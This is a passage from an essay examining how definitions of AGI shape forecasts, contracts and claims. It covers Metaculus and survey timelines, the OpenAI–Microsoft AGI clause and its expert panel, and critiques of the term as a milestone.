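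Halperin would look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to them. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases.

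This is reasonable evidence that investors didn't expect Astra to transform the economy soon. It is weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because growth also depends on how quickly firms adopt a system, what it costs and whether regulators allow it. A model could match a well-educated adult on every test and still have little effect on growth for years, so defining AGI by its economic effects sets another standard, separate from test performance.

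### How dates move with the definition

Forecasters usually have to write down what would count as AGI so that people can later judge whether they were right. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with such definitions. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032, 50 months later.

Both questions require one system to pass every test on a short list, which is the worst-case criterion applied to a small task family. The weaker question's list contains a conversation test, a language puzzle, school mathematics and an old video game. The stronger one replaces these with a harder conversation test, expert questions in many subjects, programming problems and the physical assembly of a model car. A forecaster can therefore give the two questions different dates while holding a single view of how fast AI is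 improving.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The experts put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%. Quoting "2050" without the condition overstates their confidence.

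The institute's definition is much harder to meet than Metaculus's in most respects, but it doesn't require a robot. A system that surpassed the best lawyers and programmers but couldn't assemble a model car might meet the institute's definition before Metaculus's. A system as uneven as X could therefore meet the two definitions in either order.

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts show an even larger gap. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

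| Question | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts: every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts: every occupation | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts answers probably arose because the word "occupation" led people to imagine whole jobs, with all their awkward parts, while "task" led them to imagine something smaller. The definitions themselves make the gap hard to explain, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. A difference of opinion between the two groups of researchers is also an unlikely explanation, since they came from the same pool.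 A written definition therefore doesn't guarantee that people picture the same thing when they answer.

The institute's experts and superforecasters used the same definition, so the gap of only three years between their forecasts is mostly a difference of opinion. The gap of about 18 years between the institute's experts and Metaculus's stronger question reflects differences in both opinion and definition, because different people were answering a question with a different definition.

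Asking one forecaster for a date under each definition shows how much of a disagreement comes from the definitions and how much from expectations about progress. Suppose Ann expects AGI in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2050, but Ann is using a weaker definition. If Ann's date under Ben's definition is 2035, then seven of the 22 years come from the definition and 15 from a disagreement about progress. Similarly, Marcus and Brundage disagreed about how fast AI would improve, so they agreed in advance on the tasks and the number of successes for their bet.

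Statements about how close AGI is need the same care. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman described himself earlier in 2026 as "70 to 80% there". He expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer within a couple of years. That is a fairly clear task family, but the percentage could refer to the share of those tasks AI can do, the share of the research finished, or his confidence. By September he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Without knowing what the percentage measured, nobody can tell how much of the change came from progress and how much from a different standard.

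### A definition that two companies had to agree on

Contracts need more precision, because one side can gain a lot of money from a favourable reading. Jacobs reported in March 2026 that terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, depended on whether AGI had been "achieved".

Under OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable technology because of the other party's judgement. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" would have given Microsoft little protection, since the board could have chosen which tasks to count, how to weight them and what score to require.

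In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. This threshold made the contract more definite, because accountants can check profits much more easily than a panel of scientists can check generality.

But this is an odd definition of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, while a system that could do any human job might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Whether a system qualified would also depend on competition, because a rival with an equally good model would force prices down. These problems need not matter to the companies, because their contract had to settle how long Microsoft would share in the returns, and profit is a sensible measure for that.

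In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A remark like Brockman's at the Astra briefing would not have been enough. The companies did not say in their announcement what standard the panel would apply.

Leaving a vague term to a panel is a familiar legal solution, and courts decide what counts as "reasonable care" without a complete list in advance. A panel works less well if its members disagree about what matters, because the verdict then depends on who appoints them. Suppose three panellists judge system X with a pass mark of 0.55. They give physical planning 10%, 30% and 60% of the weight, and split the rest equally between coding and writing. X scores about 0.79, 0.66 and 0.46, so it passes by two votes to one. If the middle panellist is replaced by someone who gives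 physical planning 50%, the new panellist's score for X is about 0.53, and X fails by two votes to one.

The October terms also made the verdict matter less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032, even for systems developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Both sides can check a date without measuring intelligence, and the fixed dates limited how much either could lose from an unexpected verdict. Payments from OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel, so its verdict kept some financial importance.

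### Whether a date for AGI is a category error

Majumdar calls AGI timelines category errors because he objects to the idea of a single event at which a system changes from "non-AGI" to "AGI", whatever the tasks. His objection therefore applies to any forecast that gives a date but no task distribution.

A forecast of AGI that doesn't specify a task distribution is incomplete, like an invitation to a call at three o'clock that doesn't give the time zone. The forecaster can fix it by specifying the distribution. "Category error" is therefore too strong a name for the omission, because no extra information could make sense of a real category error, such as asking what colour Tuesday is.

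His objection is also weak against forecasts like Metaculus's, which list the tests a system must pass. It applies better to Huang's announcement that AGI exists now, which gave no tests or other details.

One reply is that the term is vague but still useful. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to "the Bay Area". A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know exactly where the region ends, because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are all in roughly the same direction. The driver can choose a route and estimate the fuel, and leave the exact address for later.

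The comparison works for decisions that come out the same under every reasonable definition. For example, a government that wants safety rules in place before AGI, and needs five years to write them, could start in 2026 if it took any of the dates before 2050 seriously. It wouldn't have to decide whether the definition of AGI should include a model car task. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, makes a similar argument in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He says a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI, though he doesn't think Astra has proved that AGI has arrived. He reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim that an era has begun, like the smartphone era, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test.

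The comparison works only if the possible destinations lie in roughly the same direction from the starting point. A developer who wants to improve coding and one who wants to improve physical planning may need different data, machines and staff from the first day, so neither can work out what to do from the direction "towards AGI". Vagueness also matters more on arrival. A driver who has crossed the country still needs an address, and a company whose payments stop at AGI needs to know whether AGI has been reached. By September 2026, AI systems met some definitions of AGI but not others, so a rough direction was no longer enough.

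### Doing without the term

Some researchers would rather stop using AGI as a goal or milestone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already found that definitions of AGI rest on conflicting values. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They recommend that researchers state more specific goals, accept that several can be worthwhile at once, and involve more people in choosing them.

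The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They think no level of capability would have sudden effects on the economy or on security, because those effects depend on how people deploy AI, and deployment usually takes a long time. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone that anyone could observe, with obvious consequences, but a business or a government could not work out what to do the next day from a declaration that some model is AGI.

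Their argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a task distribution, because a precise threshold can still be unimportant. A country's population passing 50 million, for example, changes very little. Someone who expects AI to speed up progress sharply by automating AI research would disagree with them about whether the effects will be sudden. That person would still do better to name the ability to do AI research as the milestone, since a system might have this ability long before it could pass as a well-educated adult in other respects.

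Most practical purposes can be served by more specific terms than "AGI". A hospital that wants an AI system to diagnose illness can test it on diagnosis, and TechRadar similarly points out that an AI lawyer doesn't need to understand five-dimensional topology. A contract can refer to profits or dates, and a forecast can list its tests. "AGI" is harder to replace in discussions of machines that could take over most kinds of human thinking, whatever those turn out to be. Goldfeder and colleagues proposed "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a substitute but left open which tasks have "utility", and another new name for the same broad idea would probably have the same gap.
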